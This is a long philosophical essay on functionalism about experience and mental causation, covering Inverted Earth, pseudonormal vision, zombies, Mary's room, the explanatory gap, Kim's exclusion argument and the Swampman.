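*Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) describes a case that requires no relearning. On Inverted Earth everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so strawberries are green and the sky is yellow. People there call green things "red" and yellow things "blue". Scientists abduct you in your sleep, fit you with lenses that invert colours and leave you on Inverted Earth. The lenses cancel out the difference in colours, so when you wake, strawberries look as they always have, and everyone agrees that they are "red".

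At first you are wrong about the strawberries, because by "red" you still mean red. Block argues that after enough years your words and thoughts will adjust to your surroundings, and when you call a strawberry "red" you will be judging, correctly, that it is green. Green things will then cause a state in you that guides your thoughts and actions about green things, but it will feel the way seeing red felt on Earth.

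Block aims the Inverted Earth case at "long-arm" functionalists, who include things in the outside world in their functional roles. It is not an objection to a fine-grained functionalist whose roles include nothing outside the body. Your nervous system does the same things on Inverted Earth as it did on Earth, so this functionalist would expect your experience to stay the same.

Selected-effect functionalists need a different answer, because they define functions partly by things outside the body. On Dretske's theory, your visual states represent what they evolved to detect. Your ancestors evolved on Earth, so the state that strawberries cause in you still represents red however long you stay away, and your experience does not change. The philosopher Fiona Macpherson objects that if your beliefs adjust while your experiences do not, you will be permanently wrong about your own experience.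 You will say that strawberries look "red", meaning green, when they look red to you.

Dretske's answer also works only for cases about travellers to Inverted Earth. Suppose a species evolved there with colour-inverting lenses in its eyes and a nervous system just like ours behind them. When a member of this species looks at a green strawberry, its brain does what yours does when you look at a red one. Dretske would have to say that its experience differs from yours because, in its species, that brain activity evolved to detect green. Anyone who agrees with Block that experience depends on what is physically inside a person will take this as a counterexample to the selected-effect view.

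### The lopsided shape of colour

An inversion would be easier to detect than Locke supposed, because human colour experience is not symmetrical in hue, lightness and saturation (vividness). The most saturated yellows are lighter than the most saturated blues. A man with yellow and blue exchanged would therefore judge the most saturated colours he called "blue" to be lighter than the most saturated ones he called "yellow", and a psychologist could detect this. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so a man with every hue exchanged for its opposite would be unable to tell apart some bluish reds that other people can distinguish.

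The vision scientist Stephen Palmer described three inversions that avoid the problem with lightness. Red could swap with green, blue could swap with yellow along with black and white, or all three pairs could swap at once. But other asymmetries remain. Dark yellow is brown, which looks quite unlike yellow, while dark blue still looks blue. Red seems warm and blue seems cool, perhaps not only because we associate them with fire and water.

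Shoemaker and Block replied that functionalists have to account for all possible perceivers, not just human ones. Shoemaker considered people who see only in black, white and shades of grey, and thought these shades could be swapped more easily than colours. Block imagined people much like us whose colour experiences have no asymmetries that would reveal a swap. He pointed out that a functionalist could hardly say that our experiences are functional states and theirs are not. The philosophers David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that such people are impossible, because any system of perceived qualities must be asymmetrical.

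Block's reply is fair against any general theory of what experience is, but it loses much of the appeal of the inverted spectrum, which seemed like it might be true of one's neighbour. Each asymmetry in human colour vision is a difference between the functional roles of two colour experiences. The more of these differences a functionalist includes, the fewer inversions remain possible.

### Exchanged pigments

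Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, argued that there might be real people with inverted colour experience. Human colour vision depends on three types of light-sensitive cell in the retina, called B-, G- and R-cones, which normally contain three different pigments. In the simple model she uses, two channels carry comparisons of their average stimulation to the brain:

C₁ = r − g

C₂ = g + r − b

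Here r, g and b stand for the stimulation of the three types of cone. Things look reddish when C₁ is positive and greenish when it is negative. C₂ works the same way for yellow and blue.

One gene variant causes R-cones to contain the pigment normally found in G-cones, and another does the reverse. A person with only one of these variants has the same pigment in both types of cone, so r always equals g, C₁ is always zero, and the person is red–green blind. Nida-Rümelin reports that, on a widely accepted model of how such defects are inherited, both variants can be active in the same person, which swaps the two pigments.

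Suppose a ripe tomato stimulates normal R-cones to level 8, G-cones to level 3 and B-cones to level 1. C₁ is then 5, which is reddish, and C₂ is 10. In a person with exchanged pigments, r is 3 and g is 8, so C₁ is −5 and C₂ is still 10. The tomato should look greenish, with its yellow component unchanged. He still calls it "red" because he grew up hearing people call tomatoes "red". Colour scientists call such people *pseudonormal*, and T. P. Piantanida estimated in 1974 that they make up about 14 in 10,000 males.

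Nida-Rümelin's argument does not depend on pseudonormal people actually existing. She holds that a philosophical theory should not rule out as incoherent a hypothesis that scientists take seriously. Some functionalists take "seeing red" simply to mean being in a state with a certain causal role. If pseudonormal people match everyone else in that role, these functionalists must say that the inversion that scientists predict makes no sense.

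A functionalist could reply that an R-cone is by definition a cone that responds to light as R-cones normally do. Swapping the pigments would then also swap which type each cell counts as, and tomatoes would look red to everyone. Nida-Rümelin answers with the case of a man whose pigments are swapped in adulthood. Colour scientists would expect him to report a dramatic change in how things look, but on the proposed definition nothing has changed.

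The evidence for actual cases is weak. Ross replied that nobody knows whether anyone has exchanged pigments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* now describes red–green inversion of this kind as unlikely. The prediction also requires the connections behind the cones to stay the same when the pigments are swapped. If the developing visual system sorted cones by the signals they sent, a pseudonormal person would see tomatoes as everyone else does.

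Although pseudonormal vision is only a hypothesis, it affects the versions of biological functionalism differently. Fine-grained functionalists can agree that tomatoes look green to a pseudonormal person, because his nervous system is doing something different: C₁ is −5 in him and 5 in other people. Selected-effect functionalists can agree too, since the negative state of the channel presumably evolved to signal green. The case is awkward for organismic functionalists, because he finds food and avoids injury as well as anyone. If only a state's contribution to staying alive mattered, his experience of tomatoes would be the same as ours. They do better to say that self-maintenance is necessary for having any experience at all, and that explaining the difference between red and green requires a more detailed description.

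### How much room does fine detail leave?

Inverting experience while keeping even the fine detail fixed would require a nervous system in which the states for red and green could swap places without altering any pattern of timing, chemistry or connection. The toy theory of pain allowed such a swap when nothing distinguished distress from the desire for relief. Brains are unlikely to be so symmetrical, but Block could again ask about a possible creature whose red and green circuits were perfect mirror images.

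A functionalist could reply that such a creature has two different experiences, but that there is no fact about which of them matches our experience of red. The functionalist need say this only about perfectly symmetrical creatures. The reply would be hard to accept if it meant that nobody's experiences can be compared with anyone else's, since we ordinarily suppose that tomatoes look the same to most people. For asymmetrical creatures like us, the fine-grained version mostly rules out inversion.

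It is less clear that fine biological detail explains why red looks the way it does. The philosopher Austen Clark tried to explain colour experiences through the similarities among them, and those similarities through neurophysiology and the psychology of perception. Chalmers and Joseph Levine objected that relations among experiences do not capture the individual experiences. A description of every connection in the visual system might show that red and green must look different, but not why either looks as it does.

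In Ross's more extreme version of the inverted spectrum, surgeons invert your colour vision and later find that your brain has rewired itself to its original state, yet tomatoes still look green to you. If this is possible, experience can vary while everything in the brain stays the same, and functionalists can't answer the objection by adding neural detail. But this story is much harder to believe than Locke's, and critics of physicalism have a simpler one.

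### A world of zombies

Block and Fodor also suggested that a system might have the right functional organization and no experience at all. This is the problem of *absent qualia*, and Block's nation is one example. In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker replied that inverted qualia are possible but absent qualia are not. His main argument was that we know our pains have a feel because that feel causes us to believe they do. If a state with no feel could have exactly the same effects, we could not tell by introspection that our own pains feel like anything.

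Against an absent-qualia case built on coarse roles, biological functionalists can say that the system lacks some function that matters. Chalmers blocks this reply in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). His *zombie* is physically identical to a conscious person, down to the last particle, but there is nothing it is like to be one. We can imagine a whole world of zombies with the same history as ours. Let P stand for all the physical facts about our world, past and present, B for all the facts about biological functions, and Q for the fact that someone is having an experience. The argument then runs as follows:

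1. We can coherently conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. Whatever we can coherently conceive of in this way is possible.
3. So P could be true and Q false.
4. Necessarily, if P is true, B is true.
5. So B could be true and Q false.

The first three lines are a simplified form of Chalmers's argument against physicalism. The other two lines extend it to biology. A zombie's heart pumps blood, its cells rebuild their membranes, and its neurons have the same chemistry and timing as ours. Its ancestors survived because they guarded their injuries, so its states have the same selected-effect functions. Organismic, fine-grained and selected-effect functionalists will therefore find no function that it lacks.

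A biological functionalist could escape by denying line 4, but would then have to hold that physics does not determine all the functions of living things, much as vitalists thought life required a special force. Chalmers points out that explaining life means explaining how organisms grow, reproduce and maintain themselves, and physical processes can do all of this. Lines 1 and 2 are better targets, and neither is specific to biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a state of affairs can be coherent without being possible. Reflecting on the word "gold" would never reveal that gold has atomic number 79, yet nothing could be gold without that atomic number.

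Chalmers does not believe that zombies exist. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he uses cases in which chips replace neurons to argue that minds depend on abstract causal organization. But he thinks experience depends on that organization through a law of nature, which could have been different. A biological functionalist might likewise make the weaker claim that, under our laws of nature, biological functions are always accompanied by experience, but a dualist can accept that too. A functionalist has to say that experience consists in performing the functions, and the zombie argument challenges that claim.

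### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson reached a similar conclusion in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) by imagining a scientist named Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew every physical fact, Jackson argued, what she learns is not a physical fact.

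Jackson's Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision, so a biological functionalist cannot object that she has learned only the computations in the visual system. She also knows how ions cross each membrane, how quickly each signal arrives, what colour vision did for her ancestors, and how seeing red would affect her pulse, since these facts are physical or follow from the physical facts. If she learns a new fact when she first sees a red tomato, it is not one of these.

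The biological functionalist might say instead that knowing about a function is different from performing it. Knowing everything about digestion does not digest any food, and Mary had never been in the state her books described. This reply is reasonable, but a computational functionalist can likewise say that knowing everything about a program is different from running it. Both can also accept Lewis's explanation that Mary gains no new information, only new abilities, such as imagining red and recognizing it by sight.

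### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, claims less than Chalmers or Jackson. He accepts that pain may be a physical state, but argues that this would leave something unexplained, which he calls the *explanatory gap*. He contrasts "heat is the motion of molecules" with "pain is the firing of C-fibres". Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules can do everything that heat does, such as making mercury expand, and this leaves nothing about heat to explain. The firing of C-fibres similarly explains how injury makes us pull away. But there is more to pain than what it does, and the firing doesn't explain why it should feel like pain rather than like something else or nothing at all.

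He argues that functionalists have the same problem. Even if pain is a functional state, we can ask why a state with that function should feel the way pain does. The question remains if the function is biological rather than computational. Suppose pain is whatever protects an organism's ability to keep itself going. This explains why pain is hard to ignore, but a critic can still ask why a state with this function should feel like anything.

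The explanatory gap also makes it harder to choose between computational and biological functionalism. Levine imagines aliens who act as if they feel pain but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" open when our C-fibres would fire. If we knew what makes C-fibre firing hurt, we could check whether D-valves had it too. Without an explanation, we cannot say how similar to us the aliens must be to feel pain, which was also the problem with the Martian. Levine notes that this applies to functional similarity as much as to physical similarity.

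Computational functionalists require less similarity to humans for a system to share our experiences than fine-grained functionalists do, and both theories can fit the human case. Levine argues that correlations found in humans do not show which standard is right. Biological functionalists have not yet explained why particular biological functions feel as they do. Such an explanation would therefore give them an advantage that thought experiments about colour do not.

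### Two replies that both sides can use

Many physicalists accept that the gap exists but attribute it to the way we think. We use *phenomenal concepts* to think about an experience by having, remembering or imagining it, and scientific concepts to think about what goes on in the brain. On this view, both kinds of concept can refer to the same state, but we can't reason from one to the other, so we can always conceive of the brain state without the experience. Mary gains a new concept of a state she already knew about under a scientific description.

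Chalmers answered with a dilemma. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of us who lack phenomenal concepts, then physical facts do not explain why we have those concepts. If we cannot, then zombies have the concepts too, so the concepts do not explain the knowledge of experience that we have and zombies lack. Physicalists can question whether he has described our knowledge neutrally, since saying that we know something zombies don't assumes that zombies are possible.

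Illusionists deny that there is any such extra knowledge. Keith Frankish, who gave *illusionism* its name, holds that experiences seem to have special felt qualities but do not really have them, so science needs to explain only why they seem to. Dennett prepared the way in *Quining Qualia* (1988) by attacking the idea of qualities that are private, beyond description and directly known to the person who has them. Illusionists accept that people have pains, see red and mind being hurt, but deny that these states have a further quality that a zombie would lack. The obvious objection is that when a pain seems to hurt, it hurts, so the seeming itself needs explaining.

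Neither reply depends on what kind of function an experience is. A phenomenal concept could refer to a computational state or to the regulation of a body, and a brain could misrepresent either. But illusionism may weaken the case for requiring biology. If the task is to explain why people judge that they have special inner qualities, the relevant functions are those that produce the judgements, and judging seems to be among the easiest functions to carry out on a computer. A biological functionalist who is also an illusionist would have to show that metabolism or neural chemistry helps produce the illusion in a way that computation could not.

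### Inside a living cell

Some biological functionalists think that a better description of living activity would itself narrow the gap. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith aims to show how life can be understood in terms of physical processes, simple forms of cognition in terms of life, and experience in terms of those forms of cognition. He thinks that taking these steps in order makes the question of how matter could be conscious look less hopeless, though he doesn't claim to close the gap completely.

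Godfrey-Smith starts with a thought experiment from 1714, in which Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill. At a scale of millionths of a millimetre, molecules in water are in constant motion, and water molecules strike each larger one trillions of times a second. The biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls this a molecular storm. The working parts of a cell are too weak to overpower the storm, so they work by nudging random movements in useful directions.

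According to Godfrey-Smith, we trust our sense that matter could not feel because we picture matter as gears and levers, which is not how brains work. He also has a more general explanation of why zombies seem possible. We can imagine a brain by imagining looking at it, and we can imagine a pain by imagining having it. These are separate acts, so we can always do one without the other. We could do this even if pains were brain processes, so our ability to imagine zombies is no evidence either way.

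The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction if they are getting worse. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it has no boundary to maintain and nothing to seek or avoid. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks a bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than a camera does, and is a subject in a minimal sense.

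A critic can accept every detail of this account and still object that it explains only more functions. Levine's question about pain also applies to bacteria, because we can ask why maintaining a boundary should feel like anything. Godfrey-Smith's own view leaves room for this question. He takes seriously the idea that all living things have some experience, but his working assumption is that being a minimal subject is not enough, and that experience requires richer forms of sensing and acting, such as those that animals developed. He describes the step that needed explaining, from a subject that feels nothing to one that feels something, in terms of what animals can do.

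He can fairly answer that part of the original puzzle was how a physical system could have a point of view at all, and that self-maintenance partly explains this. We can use it to identify the subject for whom things go well or badly, which we can't do with a list of computations. But his reasons for distrusting our intuitions also help computational functionalists, who can use his point about imagination unchanged. They cannot say that a laptop contains a molecular storm like a cell's, since engineers design its parts to behave predictably. Still, if we can't safely infer that a brain feels nothing from how its mechanism looks, we can't safely infer it about a circuit board either.

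## Do functions have causal power, and does a mind need an evolutionary past?

Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, so they face a serious problem if mental states cause nothing. Crane, in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, considers it essential to functionalism that the reality of mental states depends on their causal power. Jaegwon Kim argued that brain states already cause everything that mental states are supposed to cause. Block argued that being in a state defined by its effects does not cause those effects.

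Both arguments depend on which properties of a cause produce its effect. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) uses Fred Dretske's example of a singer who shrieks "Peace and quiet" and breaks a glass. The pitch and loudness broke the glass, and the meaning of the words had nothing to do with it. When someone in pain pulls her hand away from a stove, we can ask whether being in pain helps cause the movement, as the pitch helped break the glass, or is irrelevant to it, as the meaning was.

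### One cause too many

Kim aimed his argument at non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical to them. Most functionalists belong to this group because they think many different physical states can realize pain. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, reconstruct the version that Kim published in 2005. Applied to pain, it runs roughly as follows:

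1. Suppose that a person's pain causes a desire for relief.
2. The desire depends on a physical state of the person, N₂, which guarantees that the desire is present.
3. So the pain causes the desire by causing N₂.
4. The pain also depends on a physical state, N₁, which guarantees that the pain is present.
5. Since N₁ guarantees the pain and the pain causes N₂, N₁ causes N₂.
6. The pain is not identical to N₁.
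7. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless those causes overdetermine it.
8. The pain and N₁ do not overdetermine N₂.
9. So the pain does not cause N₂, which contradicts step 3.

*Overdetermination* happens when two independent causes produce the same effect. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, a lit match falls into the rubbish just as lightning strikes the house, and either alone would have burned the house down. The pain and N₁ are not independent, because N₁ cannot occur without the pain.

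Kim rules out the pain as the cause and keeps N₁ because he thinks every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The success of neuroscience and the conservation laws of physics support this claim. The argument also applies to behaviour if we skip the first two steps and begin by supposing that the pain causes a physical event, such as an arm movement.

These steps apply whether or not pain is a computational state. If pain is whatever state protects an organism's ability to keep itself going, it still depends on some physical state of the organism, and that physical state still seems sufficient for whatever happens next. As Marras and Yli-Vakkuri note, Kim wrote that mental properties depend on "physical/biological" properties. This helps biological functionalists only if they identify pain with a particular biological state, such as activity in certain neurons, because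 a biological function that different mechanisms could perform is as much a role as a computational one.

Steps 6 and 7 are less secure than they look. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri observe that step 7 sounds like a tautology. If "overdetermine" only means "are both sufficient causes of", the step is a tautology and rules nothing out. If it means "are independent sufficient causes of", the step implies that an event can't have two sufficient causes when one depends on the other. Non-reductive physicalists think that mental and physical causes are related in this way, so Kim needs to argue for the step.

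Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object most strongly to an assumption behind step 6. Kim treats an event as an object's having a property at a time, so if being in pain and being in N₁ are different properties, having one and having the other are two events. Donald Davidson and others held that a single event can have both properties. On their view the pain is the neural event, so there is no second cause to exclude. This answers the argument as Kim stated it, but the example of the singer shows why the worry returns. Her shriek was also a single event, and we could still ask which of its properties broke the glass.

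### Where would the powers go?

Block argues that Kim's reasoning proves too much. If a sufficient cause at one level excludes causes at any higher level, then biochemical states exclude neural states, atomic states exclude biochemical ones, and so on down. Physicists don't know whether there is a lowest level, and if there isn't one, Kim's reasoning implies that nothing causes anything.

Block imagines a lawyer who uses this to defend a tobacco company. The lawyer argues that physicists don't know whether matter has a bottom level, so it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death, and his client should not pay. Block thinks we should reject the principle that leads to this defence.

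Kim replied that causal power stops draining to lower levels wherever a higher-level property is identical to an arrangement of smaller parts. Water loses no causal power to H₂O, because water is H₂O. Block answered that there is no such identity when different arrangements can make up the same property. Diamond and glass are both rigid, though only diamond is a crystal, and rigidity plays the same part in the laws of motion for both. It is hard to believe that rigidity causes nothing just because different arrangements can make it up.

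If Block is right, being in pain has at least as good a claim to causal power as being rigid, or as any physiological property with more than one physical basis. This should reassure computational functionalists as much as biological ones, since engineers also explain what machines do by properties that different circuits can share.

### Dormitive pills

In a comedy by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He has said only that opium puts people to sleep because it has something that puts people to sleep. Block used the idea against functionalism in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). His later paper *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* defines the property as follows:

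x is dormitive if and only if ∃G (G causes sleep & x has G)

In words, x has some property or other that causes sleep. Phenobarbital and diazepam cause sleep through different chemical structures. When someone takes a diazepam pill and falls asleep, the structure of diazepam causes her to sleep. The fact that the pill has some property or other with this effect doesn't seem to be a further cause.

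Lewis's method produces a definition of pain with the same form. To be in pain is to be in some state that tissue damage causes and that causes distress and a desire for relief. If being dormitive does not cause sleep, then being in pain, defined this way, does not cause a desire for relief.

Block allowed an exception for when someone recognizes the property. A person who knows that a pill is dormitive may fall asleep because she expects to, even before the chemical has had time to work. But pain makes people pull away from hot stoves before they recognize anything, so the exception won't help functionalists much.

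Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, argues that treating functional properties as causes alongside their realizers counts the same cause twice. She defines a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to bring about and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her cat becomes one when he crosses the desk in search of affection and treads on the "k" key. The pressure of his paw makes the "k" appear, and his being a letter-maker contributes nothing more. Such properties are also abundant. The pillowcases on her washing line are disposed to move exactly as they are now moving in exactly this wind, but nobody would list that disposition among the causes of their movement.

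Other philosophers put the problem in terms of logic. They say a functional state has certain effects by definition, but a cause should be connected with its effects only by the way the world happens to work. Beebee thinks functionalists can answer this version, because pain only *typically* causes wincing. She can sometimes get through a blood test without wincing, though it still hurts. Her own version is harder to answer, because a cat can also be a letter-maker without making a letter appear, yet being a letter-maker still isn't what puts the "k" on the screen.

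The same reasoning applies to a computational state. The vending machine is in S2 if it is in some state in which a nickel gets a Coke, but a lever or a relay releases the can. Suppose an organismic functionalist defines a bodily feeling partly as a state that raises blood pressure when it has fallen too low. Particular nerves and hormones raise the pressure, and being in some state that raises it seems to have no further effect. A fine-grained functionalist can specify which chemical a state releases and how quickly. Fewer mechanisms then fit the definition, but it still describes a state by its effects.

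Selected-effect functionalists avoid the problem of the dormitive pill because they define a state by what its ancestors did. A state can have such a function without performing it, just as a malformed heart has the function of pumping blood even if it can't pump. So if a state has the function of making an animal guard its injuries, we are not just repeating the definition when we say that the state is making the animal guard one now. But these functionalists must then explain how the past could matter to what the animal does now.

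### Saying that pain is the realizer

On Lewis's version of functionalism, human pain is the neural state that plays the pain role, so step 6 of Kim's argument is false and pain causes whatever that neural state causes. Kim recommended something similar for thoughts. He did not think it would work for the way pain feels, because he doubted that anyone could define that functionally.

Functionalists who respond this way give up some of the generality that made their view attractive. Kim considers the law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. He says it holds for humans because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it to hold for Martians with different wiring. "Pain" might then be like "jade", which names two different minerals.

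Lewis also admitted that his answer has a limit. In a passage Beebee quotes, he says that pain events are pains "only accidentally". The neural event that makes you wince may essentially be a firing of neurons. It is a pain because states of its kind play the pain role in creatures like you, which they might not have done. So the pain causes the wince in virtue of being a firing of neurons rather than a pain, much as the singer's words broke the glass in virtue of being loud.

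Lewis added that if "firing" and "neuron" are names for whatever occupies a certain role, we must look for a more physical description. This is awkward for biological functionalists, who tend to agree with Lycan that being a neuron is itself a role. If they identify pain with a neural state, they may only be identifying it with another role. If they look further for something that isn't a role, they may end up with a chemical or physical description that no longer includes biological functions.

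### Defending causes at a higher level

Many philosophers would rather defend the causal power of the role itself. James Woodward, and Christian List with Peter Menzies, do so by treating causes as things that make a difference to their effects. Suppose a man takes an aspirin because he is in pain, and N₁ realizes his pain. If N₁ had not occurred, a slightly different neural state might have realized the pain instead, and he would still have taken the aspirin. If he had not been in pain, he would not have taken it. By this test, the pain made the difference more clearly than N₁ did. The pain can be a cause even if there is also a sufficient physical cause, because one thing's making a difference to an effect does not prevent another from being sufficient for it.

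Beebee finds difference-making a promising answer to Kim but not to the problem of the dormitive pill. In one example, Jagbir smiles at Jake, and Jake smiles back. Jagbir also has the property of *smiling or climbing Everest*. If she had done neither, Jake would not have smiled, so this contrived property also passes the difference-making test. Defenders of difference-making therefore need a rule that excludes such properties, and Beebee expects any plausible rule to exclude functional properties too.

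Louise Antony suggested that genuine causal properties are those that figure in reliable generalizations, and that we pick them out with well-established words such as "pain". Beebee replies that "fatal" and "hallucinogen" are well-established words too. People who have fatal accidents reliably die, but the accident's being fatal does not cause their deaths.

Functionalists could accept Beebee's conclusion and argue that it does limited harm to their view. She points out that it concerns only properties. Events that are pains still cause winces, and it is still informative to learn that someone is in pain. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explain how a property can be informative in this way without itself causing anything. If water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some particular molecules broke it. But a list of those molecules would leave out that the water was boiling, which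 made it almost certain that some molecules or other would hit the glass hard enough to break it. Being in pain may similarly ensure that some neural state or other causes the hand to pull away.

That is less than most people believe about their pains, but it may be enough for a functionalist. Biological and computational functionalists can both take this position. Beebee's argument applies to any property that we define by its effects, and biologists use many of these, such as being a toxin or a predator.

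### A man made by lightning

Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) tells a story that has become the standard objection to historical theories of the mind. Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby and reduces his body to its elements. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact physical copy of him, the Swampman. It walks out of the swamp, seems to recognize his friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it recognizes nobody, since it has never met anyone, and that it means nothing by the sounds it makes.

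Davidson's argument was about how people learn words and did not involve evolution, but the Swampman also has no ancestors. His heart pumps blood, but there were no earlier versions of it for natural selection to favour for pumping. The same is true of his other organs and his brain states, so none of them has a selected-effect function. If a state must have such a function to be a mental state, the Swampman has no mind. On that view, he is not in pain when he burns his hand, even though he shouts, pulls it away and has the same nerve activity that Davidson would have had.

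The Swampman case is almost the reverse of the zombie argument, in which a creature with all our biological functions might still lack experience. The Swampman has no selected-effect functions, but the critic says he would have experience anyway. Even a strict physicalist can make this objection, because the Swampman is extremely improbable but breaks no law of nature.

The theory seems even stranger when applied to his descendants. If he has children and natural selection acts on their children, some later generation will have states with selected-effect functions. According to the theory, that generation will be the first in the family to feel pain, although their brains may work exactly as his did.

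### How could the past move a hand?

Davidson and the Swampman would pull their hands away from the same stove in the same way, so the difference in their pasts makes no difference to the movement. Evolution shaped Davidson's nervous system, but it affects his behaviour now only through his present physical structure, which the Swampman shares. The problem is worse in one respect than in Kim's case, where N₁ at least guarantees that the person is in pain, because on the selected-effect theory no present state of the brain guarantees it.

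Dretske replied in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing a *triggering cause*, which sets off an effect, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician who connected the thermostat to the boiler, perhaps twenty years ago, is a structuring cause. If she had connected the thermostat to the garage door instead, the same fall in temperature would have opened the garage.

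On Dretske's view, learning allows the meaning of a brain state to affect behaviour even though meaning depends on the past. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and afterwards leaves monarchs alone. A state of its brain indicates that a monarch is present, and learning has connected this state to avoidance because of what it indicates. The sight of another monarch triggers the avoidance, but what the state indicated during learning explains why it leads to avoidance rather than pecking.

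A duplicate jay made by lightning would also avoid the butterfly, but its behavior would have no such explanation. Dretske can say that the two birds make the same movement, but only the original jay has a reason for it.

Kim called Dretske's approach a "dual explanandum" strategy because it separates the question of why the movement occurred from the question of why the brain state causes that movement. The past explains only why the brain state causes the movement, while neurons seem to explain completely why the movement occurred. Someone who wanted to know whether her pain just made her hand move may feel that Dretske has answered a different question.

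The reply is also less useful for evolution than for learning, as Dretske himself thought. He used Elliott Sober's example of a teacher who admits only children who can read at a certain level. Her selection explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, Dretske argued, natural selection explains why a population consists of animals that guard their injuries, but not why this animal is wired to do it. Karen Neander disagreed. She pointed out that selection works over many generations and, by making some genes common, makes new combinations of them far more likely, so it helps explain how complex wiring arises. If she is right, selection can be a structuring cause of innate behaviour. But it would still explain only why Davidson's nerves are connected as they are, and the Swampman's are connected in the same way.

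### Living with the Swampman

Defenders of historical theories agree that the Swampman's states lack selected-effect functions, but they disagree about what else he lacks. In 1984, before Davidson's article appeared, Millikan had described a person's accidental double. She said it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, but might be, and perhaps would have to be, conscious just as that person is. So she required a history for meaning but not for experience. In "On Swampkinds" (1996) she added that sciences such as biology study things that resemble each other for a reason. Human beings are alike because they are copied from common ancestors, whereas the Swampman is like them by accident, so she argued that what we have learned about humans gives us no grounds for predicting what he will do. That is true if we know only that a stranger has walked out of a swamp, but if we also know that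 he is a molecular duplicate of a human, physics and chemistry give us excellent grounds.

Neander compared the Swampman with a *swampcow*, an accidental duplicate of a cow. Biologists classify organs by what they are supposed to do. If a good theory of functions implied that the swampcow had no heart, only something just like one, we might readily accept this. Neander saw no reason to trust our intuitions more when the duplicate is a man. But the swampcow's blood circulates whatever we call the organ that pumps it, so only a classification is in dispute, whereas whether the Swampman's hand hurts doesn't seem to be a matter of classification.

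In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske accepted the consequence that Millikan avoided, which is that his evolutionary theory of experience implies the Swampman has no experiences. To make this easier to believe, he imagined an accidental duplicate of his Toyota, in which the needle that looks like a fuel gauge doesn't move when someone fills the tank. Nobody designed the needle to measure fuel, so it isn't broken. The example is convincing about gauges because a gauge has to represent something, but it is convincing about pain only to someone who already thinks that pain is just a kind of representation.

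In a 2001 article, David Papineau argued that the historical theory is a scientific identification, like "water is H₂O", and not an analysis of what we mean by "belief". We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else, but this doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. Similarly, imaginary swampmen don't refute a theory about the states that play the role of beliefs in the actual world.

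Papineau is right that an intuition about such a remote possibility is weak evidence. But chemists had positive evidence that composition is what makes something water, since they could take samples apart. Every actual animal with a mind has both the right history and the right present organization, so studying actual animals can't show which of the two makes their states mental. Papineau also does not extend his historical theory to experience. In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), he argues that the conscious character of an experience is intrinsic to the person who has it, which suggests that the Swampman would share it.

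So only Dretske uses history to explain experience itself, and he has to deny that the burn hurts Swampman. The others have a better case because they claim less. Whatever Swampman feels, it is quite plausible that he can't remember Davidson's wedding or think about Davidson's mother.

### Functions without ancestors

A biological functionalist can avoid the Swampman by choosing a different account of function. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed one in "An Organizational Account of Biological Functions" (2009). They define functions by how a living system maintains itself. On their account, a type of trait has a function in a system when three conditions hold:

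1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organization of the system.
2. The organization of the system in turn produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system contains differentiated parts that make different contributions.

A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps the blood that keeps the body's cells alive, including the heart's own. The heart's noise has no function, because it doesn't help keep the body going. The third condition rules out things like a candle flame, which helps maintain itself by melting and vaporizing the wax it burns and drawing in fresh air, but has no distinct parts with separate jobs.

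The Swampman's heart keeps him alive and his body maintains his heart, so on this account the heart has the function of pumping, and his states can have whatever biological functions a mind requires. His first moments pose a small difficulty because lightning, not his body, produced his heart. If the second condition requires the body to have produced the heart, his heart has no function until his body has begun to replace its material. An organismic functionalist could require only that the body now maintains the heart, or could accept that the Swampman gains his functions gradually. Either option is easier to believe than a delay of many generations.

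On Mossio, Saborido and Moreno's account, it is harder than on the selected-effect account to explain why a stopped heart is still supposed to pump, because it no longer contributes anything to the body. They can appeal to the type of trait it belongs to, since other hearts do pump. This works for an ordinary patient, but the Swampman is the only member of his kind, so we could compare his heart only with what it did earlier.

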